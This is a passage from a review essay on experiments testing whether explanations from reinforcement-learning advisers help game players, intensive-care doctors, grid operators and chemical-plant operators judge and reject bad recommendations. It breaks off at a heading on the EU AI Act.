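In all these experiments, people could stop and think. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in Overcooked, a fast cooking game in which a person and a program prepare soup together. The program has a *hierarchical policy*, which makes decisions on two levels. The upper level picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and the lower level picks the movements to carry it out. Since the subtasks already have names, the program can announce its current one without a separate explanation method.

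The 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers, played four 80-second rounds. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read short messages at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same messages.

The explanations did not significantly affect the score, which averaged 114 points with them and 125 without (p = 0.136). People with explanations seemed to improve faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Since their average score was lower, they may have been catching up after a worse start. The study had only enough participants to detect large effects, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

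The clearest result was that people felt less of a bond with the program when it gave spoken explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the bond at 3.23 with speech, 4.26 with text and 4.65 with no explanation. The voice quality varied between computers, which may have contributed, but Fernandes and Sardinha think the main reason is that the explanations sounded like promises, which the program then broke. Its upper level chooses a new subtask at every step, so the program could announce that it was fetching an onion and do something else a moment later. Several people who had text messages didn't notice them until the later rounds, which would have made these changes less obvious.

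Each message correctly reported the subtask at the moment the program chose it, but people understood it as a plan. The same misunderstanding could arise in a control room if a system recommends switching a substation and withdraws the advice when the next readings arrive. The operator would need to know both the reason for a recommendation and how easily it might change.

### Feeling that you understand

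Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, they rated the description of the next action and the video almost equally for understanding (3.50 and 3.56), but they were right only about half as often with the description. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with it was the second highest.

Confidence in individual answers was sometimes misleading too. With the description of the next action, people were confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, but about 28% of those were correct, and accuracy fell to 21% for the "very confident" ones. With the videos, confidence was more informative, and accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. People could therefore judge their own answers to some extent, but they seem to have had trouble noticing when an explanation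 lacked the information they needed. This is a more serious problem for an operator because a clear sentence about the next action can feel like a reason for it.

People can also learn more without feeling that they have. In the study by Septon and colleagues, reward bars improved participants' answers but did not make participants more confident or satisfied than the videos of important moments did.

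*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested a new kind of summary of how several robots divide up their tasks. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with an older kind. They rated the new summaries as more complete but not significantly easier to understand, even though the researchers had told them their scores before asking. In a second study, with 21 people and explanations of specific actions, both the answers and the ratings improved. Neither study included a group without explanations.

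A company that asks its operators which display they understand best could therefore easily pick the wrong one. It would learn more by testing them on each display with questions that have known answers.

### How close do these tasks come to judging advice?

None of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a recommendation. Two hypothetical faulty systems can illustrate how much the tasks reveal about that skill. Both recommend switching a substation. A designer mistakenly rewarded the first for keeping the flow on one line low. The second has the right reward but is using a reading from a broken meter.

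An operator could learn to predict both systems perfectly and still follow their bad advice, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that someone can judge a recommendation.

*Identifying the goal* comes closer. An operator who can tell that the first system's only goal is to keep the flow low has a good reason to distrust it. But this wouldn't help with the second system, which has the right goal. The participants who watched Ms. Pac-Man also chose from a list of four goals, whereas an operator would have to think of the mistaken goal herself.

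*Describing the system* can cover both kinds of fault, if the description includes what is wrong. The most relevant result here is therefore that people noticed the false penalties in the tank game, although only eight did. Anderson and colleagues also asked everyone what misbehaviour they had seen, if any, and when the program was likely to make a bad choice. These questions were closer to an operator's task than any of the others, but the published analysis does not include the answers.

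*Performing with the system* measures the result, which is what an employer ultimately cares about. However, the cooking game had no separate step where the person approved or rejected the program's choice. A team's score also depends on both players' skill as well as the explanations, so it cannot show whether anyone caught a mistake.

### From players to professionals

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to professionals. The tank game, for example, was new to all participants because the researchers had built it, so they had no independent idea of how large a penalty should be. A grid engineer already knows what an overload is and roughly what it costs, so she could compare a reward bar with her own estimate.

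Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. In the tank game's control group, people with more gaming experience tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44), but among people who saw both displays, the correlation was −0.19. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that experience is less useful when a display takes up most of a person's attention.

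Fernandes and Sardinha also cite a 2021 experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which people worked with a program in the building game Minecraft. Simple messages about what the program was doing improved novices' performance, but explanations made experts perform worse, presumably because they disrupted an already fluent way of working. A display that helps a trainee might therefore slow down an experienced operator.

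Overload is more likely to carry over, and may well be worse. The tank had only four possible actions, and people still struggled with 24 bars when they had several minutes to look at them. A grid operator might have hundreds of possible actions and much less time. But she would use the same display for months or years, while participants in these experiments used theirs for between a few minutes and two hours. People did not improve over 14 decisions in the tank game, which is discouraging, but 14 decisions are too few to show what a professional could learn with regular practice and feedback.

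## Do explanations help doctors reject bad treatment advice?

Intensive-care doctors usually have a treatment in mind before a computer recommends one. This gives them a way to notice bad advice, which most people in the game experiments lacked. Researchers have studied how doctors use this knowledge when treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. A computer system might therefore improve on current practice, but doctors have no correct answer to check its advice against.

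### The AI Clinician

The best-known system for this decision is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned entirely from hospital records. The developers divided the stays of 17,083 patients with sepsis into four-hour blocks, then sorted the blocks into 750 groups according to more than 40 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). Each group is one state, so the system gives the same advice to every patient in it.

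The system chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward depends on whether the patient survives. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the system with newer records, and the values in their version run from −100 for death to 100 for survival. Leaving discounting aside, a Q-value is therefore a predicted chance of survival, *p*, on a different scale:

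$$Q=100p-100(1-p)=200p-100$$

A dose with a Q-value of 70 has a predicted survival of 85%, and a dose with a Q-value of 66 has 83%. Reward decomposition would show only one bar here because the reward depends only on survival, so a patient who survives with permanent kidney damage counts the same as one who recovers fully.

The gap between two Q-values can still be useful. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the system often gives several actions similar values. If a doctor sees only the recommended dose, she can't tell whether its value is much higher than that of her own choice or almost the same.

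### Why doctors can't be sure the advice is good

The AI Clinician tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that the 2018 study found the best survival among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommendations. This is limited evidence that the recommended doses are better, because doctors give unusual doses to unusual patients, who may be more likely to die whatever the dose.

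It is also hard to estimate how many patients would survive if doctors followed the advice, because the records contain only the outcomes of the treatments doctors chose. Researchers therefore average the outcomes of patients in the records, giving more weight to those whose treatment resembled the advice. This method gives the system that Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt a value of 83.8, which would mean about 92% survival.

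However, very few patients may have received treatment close to what the system recommends. Suppose doctors agree with the system on half of all decisions, and agreement on one decision doesn't affect the next. Over three days, or 18 decisions, only about one patient in 260,000 would receive exactly the recommended treatment. The method can also use patients whose treatment partly matches, but the result may still depend heavily on a few patients.

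*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) cites criticism that early systems of this kind recommended nonsensical treatments and systematically undertreated the sickest patients. According to the paper, the methods have improved since then, but it remains unclear whether a system trained on today's records can ever do better than doctors, and none of these systems has made it into medical practice.

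The AI Clinician is still at the research stage. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of an entry in a trial register, describes an earlier study in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's advice on data from real patients. The next study would test whether the system works reliably at the bedside in four London intensive-care units. In May 2026 the entry still gave the status as "not yet recruiting". A randomised trial, which could show whether the advice helps patients, would follow.

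### Does an explanation change the dose?

Nagendran and colleagues tested how the AI Clinician's recommendations affected 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, with the first four cases as practice. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

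The researchers then compared the doses for the same patient under different conditions:

| Information added to the patient's data | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant with AI advice, with or without the explanation, but not with other doctors' doses. The table counts both increases and decreases as changes, so ordinary differences between doctors probably account for part of every figure.

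Adding the explanation made almost no difference. The doctors may hardly have read it, since they averaged 83 seconds per case with it and 79 without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The explanation was also little help in judging the dose. It listed the five features on which the patient was most similar to the average patient in the same state. Suppose a patient's temperature and heart rate are typical for her state but her kidney function is unusually poor. The list might include the first two and leave out kidney function, even though it could be the best reason to treat her differently. The list helps explain why the system put her in that state, but not why it recommends a particular dose, and it would stay the same even if a fault made the system recommend ten times as much vasopressor for that state.

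Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 1.97 on average, and the other doctors rated it at 2.22. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed advice that came with an explanation, so they are a poor measure of whether an explanation affects treatment.

Nobody knew the best dose for these patients, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved their decisions. A test of whether doctors reject bad advice has to include advice that the researchers know is bad.

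### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

For this reason, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) made up the treatment recommendations themselves in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They built a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients there, for a total of 228 cases.

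The doctor first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. She then saw the AI's recommendation and could change her doses or ask for a second opinion. Finally, she said whether she would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which involved extreme over- or underdosing. One of the unsafe recommendations was to increase vasopressors dramatically for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

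Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but they would still have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also includes cases in which the doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. This is plausible, but a request for help doesn't prove that the doctor had noticed a problem. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, 36% after safe advice and 57% after unsafe advice. Unsafe advice therefore seems to have worried some of them, but many of the requests probably reflected general caution.

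The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped also matters, because most of a useful system's advice would be safe. If a system made 2,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, and doctors stopped the same shares as in the experiment, they would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and 551 safe ones. Stopping some of the 551 would do no harm, since "safe" advice isn't necessarily the best treatment. But if the system were better than doctors on average, rejecting this much of its safe advice would cancel out a lot of the benefit.

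A doctor can refuse an extreme dose and still be influenced by it, for example by prescribing more than she had first intended. On average, the doctors changed their own vasopressor dose by 0.01 after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, in the same unit as the table above. Unsafe doses were usually much further from the doctors' own, so moving even a small part of the way towards them could change the prescription a lot. Festor and colleagues also measured each change as a share of the distance to the recommended dose, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

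### What the doctors looked at

The screen beside the bed showed the recommendation and four explanations:

- a sentence describing how much higher the Q-value of the recommended dose was than the Q-values of the alternatives
- the predicted effect of a change in dose on the patient's risk of dying in the short term
- the five features that had contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had influenced the system most in training

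The researchers had invented these too, but based them on real methods for explaining reinforcement learning. The first two are about the expected reward and the third is about the state. The fourth, which describes past cases, resembles the training episodes that helped people identify a program's goal in Ms. Pac-Man, but the doctors rated it significantly less useful than the explanations in general (1.4 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4). Perhaps three written case histories were too much to read beside a patient, since they take much longer to get through than a video of a game.

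The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38 doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself.

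Doctors fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. With only 19 doctors, this increase of about a quarter could be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to tell. The doctors may have paid more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but the experiment didn't show that they did.

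The doctors also didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may have compared the recommended dose with their own and seen that it was extreme. In that case, they wouldn't have needed an explanation to reject the advice.

Eye tracking can't show whether the doctors understood what they read, but the glasses also recorded blinks, and people tend to blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its explanations, and 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart and monitor. This suggests that they concentrated less on the AI's information, although blinking is only a rough measure of concentration.

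### What the simulation could not test

Every doctor saw explanations in every case, so it is unclear whether the explanations raised the 83%, lowered it, or had no effect.

The explanations for each patient were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor might have noticed that an explanation didn't fit an extreme dose, but she couldn't have told from the text alone whether the advice was safe, so studying it for longer might not have helped her decide.

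A real system's explanations would change with its advice, but not always in a helpful way. For example, the AI Clinician might recommend a dangerous dose because it overestimates survival at that dose, having records of few patients who received it. An explanation based on the Q-value difference would then present the same error as a reason to follow the advice. A list of past cases might be more useful, since the doctor could see that the patients were few or very different from hers.

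Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme to find out how often doctors would follow clearly dangerous advice. Doctors would probably miss more errors if the errors were smaller. The doctors in the study also had no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned for each patient and no other patients to look after.

A better experiment would be much larger. Nagendran and colleagues suggest six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If doctors stopped 83% of unsafe advice without explanations and 93% with them, then by a standard calculation researchers would need about 160 unsafe cases under each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The simulation had 76 unsafe cases in total.

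### Doctors who follow half the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues found in a 2023 study that clinicians have options besides accepting or rejecting a recommendation. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients whose data came from real records. The advice came from the rebuilt AI Clinician, and the researchers chose moments when it differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients.

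The clinicians treated the first patient without advice. For the second they saw only the recommendation, and for the third they also saw the features that had determined the patient's state. For the fourth they saw a chart of five possible treatments, with the system's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it.

The clinicians rated the advice as more useful when they saw the features, but they didn't follow it more often. They chose the same overall treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% when they had no advice. They also found the patients harder to treat when they saw the chart of alternatives than when they had no advice. One clinician, who had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein, spent extra effort trying to work out why the explanation listed a kidney measurement instead.

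Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of responding to the advice:

| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision themselves |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often accepted part of the advice and changed the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

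A clinician who negotiated might agree to start a vasopressor but add fluid, or agree to both treatments but give the fluid first and wait. Sivaraman and colleagues regard negotiating as the closest of the four behaviors to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians considered several treatments and could change the advice when they had a specific reason.

However, a compromise can be worse than either of the original plans. Suppose the system estimates these values for one patient:

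| Treatment | Q-value | Predicted survival |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor and little fluid | 70 | 85% |
| More fluid and no vasopressor | 66 | 83% |
| Vasopressor and more fluid | 50 | 75% |

Suppose the system recommends one treatment, the doctor prefers another, and the combination of the two has the lowest predicted survival of the three options. The doctor could avoid the combination if the screen showed its predicted survival, which she wouldn't learn from the recommendation or a list of features.

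The Q-values are also based on the doctor keeping the same treatment for four hours. Several clinicians said they would check the patient again much sooner. A clinician might give fluid, then add a vasopressor within two hours if the blood pressure didn't rise. The AI Clinician can't represent this plan, so none of its Q-values applies exactly.

The study had too few participants to show reliably whether the displays changed decisions. Participants also all saw the displays in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results. Since nobody knew the best treatment, the researchers couldn't tell whether the seven clinicians who ignored the advice were right to do so.

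### Showing what is unusual about a patient

Three years later, Sivaraman and colleagues tried a wider range of displays with 25 doctors completing their specialist training. The new system searched hospital records for the 100 most similar patients and showed information about them, such as their treatments and how many had survived. It didn't use reinforcement learning. Each doctor treated four patients, three of them with one of seven displays.

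One display listed which of a patient's features were typical of similar patients and which were unusual. The researchers found no case in which the typical features influenced a doctor. This fits the 2023 result, because the explanation in the experiment with 86 doctors also listed typical features.

The unusual features did affect how some doctors reasoned. For one patient, the display highlighted a history of heart-valve disease, which can make extra fluid dangerous, but gave no instructions about what to do. Four of the five doctors who saw this spent more time checking her heart. They concluded that the disease was no longer a problem and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors who treated her without AI gave her more than a litre.

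Mentioning a treatment also made doctors more likely to consider it. For another patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. A mention can help a doctor who has overlooked a good option, but it might also draw attention to a bad one. In four cases, doctors rejected their own plans after seeing that similar patients had rarely received the same treatment, so a doctor may also abandon a good plan because few others have used it.

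Only five or six doctors used each display for any one patient, and the study included no advice that the researchers knew was wrong. It is therefore better evidence of how doctors use information in their reasoning than of whether that information helps them catch errors.

### When expertise protects against bad advice

Some medical knowledge clearly helps doctors reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, about X-rays, specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice, although they also made mistakes.

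Among doctors who already work in intensive care, experience seems to matter less. In the simulation, junior doctors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%), so a hospital with no senior doctor available could lose an important safeguard. In one of the unsafe cases, the actor playing the nurse tried to persuade every doctor to accept the recommendation. Only two, both juniors, changed their minds and accepted it. In the 2023 think-aloud study, however, both clinicians who always accepted part of the advice were senior.

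Expertise probably helps most when the advice is far outside what any doctor would do. Before they saw the AI's advice, the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study differed from the group's average fluid dose by about 217 ml per hour. A recommendation that was 200 ml per hour too high could therefore look like a colleague's normal preference, and the doctor would have no obvious reason to reject it.

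Good advice can also look wrong. A reinforcement-learning system can improve on current practice only if it sometimes recommends something doctors wouldn't do. In the think-aloud study, one clinician rejected a vasopressor because doctors always try fluid first, although some research suggests that giving vasopressors early can help. A doctor who rejects whatever differs from her usual practice will catch many bad recommendations but also reject good ones that could improve her practice.

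To tell these apart, she needs evidence independent of both her habits and the system. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs. This moves blood towards the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. The AI Clinician's state doesn't include the result of this test, so it may show her that the advice is wrong even when every explanation on the screen supports it.

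## What has been tried in control rooms, and what does the law require?

A control-room operator who doubts a recommendation usually can't inspect the line or the valve herself, whereas a doctor can go back to the patient for more evidence. But unlike most doctors, the operator may have a simulator that calculates the effect of an action before she takes it.

How much an operator can check depends on how long she has. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* that grid operators anticipate most overloads and deal with them in advance, but may have only a few minutes after a sudden equipment failure. In a chemical plant, a fault can also set off many alarms at once, some of them irrelevant.

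Operators rely heavily on written procedures that tell them what to do about each alarm, but these procedures have faults. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 770 major accidents in chemical plants in which operating procedures were the second most common contributor, at 17%, behind process failures at 19%. An operator who abandons a procedure because a computer recommended something else is still accountable for that choice.

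### How programs learned to switch substations

Switching a substation costs much less than redispatching generation, but there are too many possible arrangements to check quickly. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) give an example from TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. One small region with seven controllable substations has about 200 ways to rearrange one substation, 15,000 to rearrange two and 600,000 to rearrange three. If calculating the power flows for each arrangement takes a second, checking them all takes about a week.

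TenneT's researchers tried a simple program that chose the best single change at each moment of a simulated sunny day. It reduced the overloads but couldn't remove them. A reinforcement-learning program removed them all by rearranging two or three substations over the day. The simple program didn't account for what each change would make possible later, which a Q-value includes.

Much of this research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions started by the French grid operator RTE. Entrants submit programs that have to keep a simulated grid running while demand, wind and sunshine vary. The 2020 competition added sudden line failures, and in 2021 the programs also had to report their confidence so that a human operator would know when to step in. As of 2022, even the best programs failed in over 30% of the test scenarios, and they mostly estimated their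 confidence with hand-written rules.

Fuxjäger and colleagues won the 2022 competition with a system that combines a reinforcement-learning program for switching and a conventional program for redispatching. On a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, it got through 82% of the scenarios, compared with 75% for redispatching alone, and reduced redispatching costs by 60%.

The reward for the switching program depends only on how far lines exceed their limits, so a chart of reward bars would have a single bar. Fuxjäger and colleagues give the operator a different way to examine the trade-off. She can set a preference between 0, which allows only redispatching, and 1, which allows only switching, and compare the resulting plans. They tested this on about 245 simulated days with overloads:

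| Preference for switching | Overload left, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with the switching-only plan | Redispatching, compared with the redispatching-only plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

An operator who dislikes frequent switching can see what they would have to give up to avoid it. This has an advantage over changing the weight of a reward bar by hand, because each plan covers a whole day and includes the later decisions that follow from the new preference.

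Other grid programs have a reward that designers could easily split into bars. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, describe one from 2025:

$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{survive}}+0.5\,R_{\text{overload}}+0.5\,R_{\text{cost}}$$

The program earns a constant amount for every five-minute step in which the grid stays up, and loses points for overloaded or disconnected lines and for redispatching. The bars would need some explanation, though. If the constant is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, keeping the grid running indefinitely is worth about 100 points. A blackout that is certain to happen in a little over eight hours reduces this to about 63, but no operator would think of a blackout as a loss of 37 points. The researchers also chose the three weights by trying different values, so the weights don't necessarily reflect how an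 operator would balance cost against safety. Marzari and colleagues call explanation an open challenge and plan to work on counterfactuals.

### Testing the advice before taking it

Fuxjäger and colleagues also built a prototype assistant for live operation. When it predicts that a line will exceed its limit, it searches for ways to prevent this and shows the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator can simulate how each option would change the power flows before confirming one. The assistant also checks whether the grid would still be secure if any single component failed afterwards.

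The simulation predicts how heavily each line will be loaded, in units the operator uses every day, so its prediction is easier to judge than a Q-value. The prediction also doesn't depend on the program's reward or training, but it doesn't explain why the program recommended an action.

A power-flow simulation of the recommended action can expose some faults that an explanation might miss. If a system recommends switching a substation only because a designer mistakenly rewarded it for keeping the flow on one line low, the simulation may show that switching overloads other lines. But if the advice is based on a reading from a broken meter, the simulation probably starts from the same reading and will make the advice look sound. The simulation also wouldn't warn the operator about a maintenance crew beside the line.

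The simulation also relies on a forecast. To test the effect of forecast errors, Fuxjäger and colleagues raised or lowered all wind power by 10%, or raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the switching actions still reduced the overloads, but a few made them far worse than doing nothing would have.

The operator can guard against this by testing each option on more than one forecast. Suppose she gets these results for the most heavily loaded line, as a percentage of its limit:

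| | Expected wind | Wind shifted to the east |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 106% | 108% |
| Switch the substation | 92% | 121% |
| Redispatch generation | 98% | 99% |

Switching looks best under the expected forecast, but redispatching is safe under both forecasts. An importance score could have shown her that the recommendation depends on the wind, but not that switching would be the worst option if the forecast were wrong.

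The prototype is a reasonable design, but Fuxjäger and colleagues evaluated only the program's plans. They didn't test whether operators make better choices with the prototype, or whether operators run the simulation at all when the first option listed looks plausible.

### Two tools in front of grid operators

TenneT has put a tool called GridOptions into one of its control rooms to propose ways to prevent overloads in the next 24 hours. It uses optimisation to search for a varied set of good plans, and its developers don't describe it as reinforcement learning. It is still relevant because it gives operators evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

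In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. The work had funding from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for critical infrastructure. An operator first looks at a table that shows when overloads will occur if nobody acts. She can then see which lines are affected, add alternative plans to the table, compare their effects and open a drawing of the exact switching actions.

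The operators did 11 small tasks with the tool. Four operators made no mistakes and needed no help, two had a question about the drawings, and the other two needed help more often. Nobody failed, and the average score was 90 out of 100, although trust in AI tools was only moderate, at 69.

Usability scored 92 and workload scored 0, the best possible result, but these figures come from only three operators. The researchers picked two of the three because they had done especially well on the tasks. The operators also worked without time pressure, and the tool never gave a poor recommendation. The results show that experienced operators can find and read the information, but not whether they would notice a bad plan, which Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing next.

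In the United States, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have worked on a tool called ACAT, which recommends what to do if a piece of grid equipment fails. It uses a neural network, but the researchers don't describe it as reinforcement learning. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a method for testing the tool and reports a trial of that method with one person.

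The method is more useful than any result from a single participant. A grid problem rarely has just one right answer, so the researchers record how long the operator takes, how much she changes on the grid, and how far the equipment is outside its limits afterwards, instead of scoring whether she agrees with an expert. A study of reliance could use the same measures to decide whether following or rejecting a recommendation led to a better result.

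### An adviser in a chemical plant

The most detailed control-room experiment with reinforcement learning took place in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Its advice comes from two models. One is an *influence diagram*, a network of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which the developers built from the physical equations of the plant. It identifies the likely fault and picks the procedure. If the procedure requires the operator to set a value, such as the flow of nitrogen into a tank, the diagram compares the possible settings:

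$$EU(a)=\sum_{h}U(a,h)\,P(h\mid\varepsilon)$$

Here *a* is a setting, *h* is an outcome, such as whether a low-pressure alarm goes off, and ε stands for the current readings. *U* is the value the designers assign to each combination of setting and outcome, and *P* is the probability of the outcome. The diagram recommends the setting with the highest total, but only as a range, such as 4 to 5 cubic metres an hour.

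A reinforcement-learning program then suggests an exact value. Its reward falls as the plant's readings get further from their targets. The screen shows 4.6 if the program suggests it, but only "4 to 5" if the program suggests 5.3, which is outside the range. The readable model therefore limits what the unreadable one can recommend. However, the operator doesn't see that the two models disagreed, which might have been a good reason to look more closely.

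The screen names the fault's probable cause and gives a shortened procedure along with the value, but it doesn't explain why 4.6 is better than 4.2.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested this advice with 47 graduate students in chemical engineering, who rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. Everyone had the full procedures on screen, and one group also had the AI's suggestions. They dealt with three faults, each for 15 to 18 minutes. The last one, a failed temperature control, set off a flood of alarms while the reactor was in danger of overheating.

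The participants with AI advice reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner and had fewer alarms. They also followed the prescribed actions more accurately and found the work less demanding. But the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were about the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues present these comparisons in a chart without giving the size of each difference, so it is hard to tell how much the advice helped.

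The participants with AI advice also had lower *situational awareness*, meaning a weaker grasp of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. The researchers measured it with questionnaires and by asking participants about the situation while they worked. The paper's conclusion mentions increased awareness, which contradicts its own results. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a separate report on the same experiment, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also warn that awareness may fall as people come to depend on the advice.

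The experiment could not show what harm this loss of awareness might do. The researchers treated the program's values as ideal and counted any departure from them as an error, so people did well if they simply followed its advice. If the advice had been wrong, those who understood the plant least would probably have been the least likely to notice.

Advice was less helpful during the flood of alarms. The group with AI was less accurate and found the work more demanding than in the easier scenarios. The program's recommended temperature kept changing, and people had trouble keeping up while they dealt with everything else. A better explanation probably wouldn't have helped them much, because they didn't have time to carry out the advice, let alone read the reasons for it.

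The comparison was part of a larger study with 92 people in four groups. Observers saw that many people who had the AI preferred the ordinary procedures (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). Some turned to the AI only when they realised they were running out of time. Several didn't immediately notice a suggestion, and others skipped important steps while following one.

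The AI's shortened version of the procedures also overlapped with the full procedures. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. This kind of under-reliance has little to do with the quality of the advice. Participants might have kept using the AI if the screen had marked which steps it had left out and why.

The participants were mostly students with an hour of training. Experienced operators might behave differently, because they would know the plant better but also have stronger habits. Abbas and colleagues examined a few participants closely, and those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the ordinary procedures.

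### Advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart. One controller might turn the faster aircraft and another the slower one. Researchers in the European project MUFASA tested whether controllers are more willing to accept advice that matches their own style.

Researchers recorded how 16 controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Later, they showed each controller disguised versions of the same situations, with advice that supposedly came from a computer. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, but they still rejected about a quarter of them.

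Both kinds of advice were workable, so the experiment measured controllers' willingness to accept advice rather than their ability to recognise bad advice. It also suggests that a rejection isn't always a considered judgement. Some controllers may have changed their minds since the recording, and others may have distrusted a solution because they thought a computer had produced it.

A later project, MAHALO, studied the same question using machine learning. Its researchers both matched advice to individual controllers' styles and varied how much of its reasoning the system displayed. The two approaches could affect errors quite differently. A system that learns a controller's style may also learn her blind spots, and she is unlikely to question advice she would have given herself. If the system displays its reasons, she can at least disagree with them.

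### What the EU AI Act asks for

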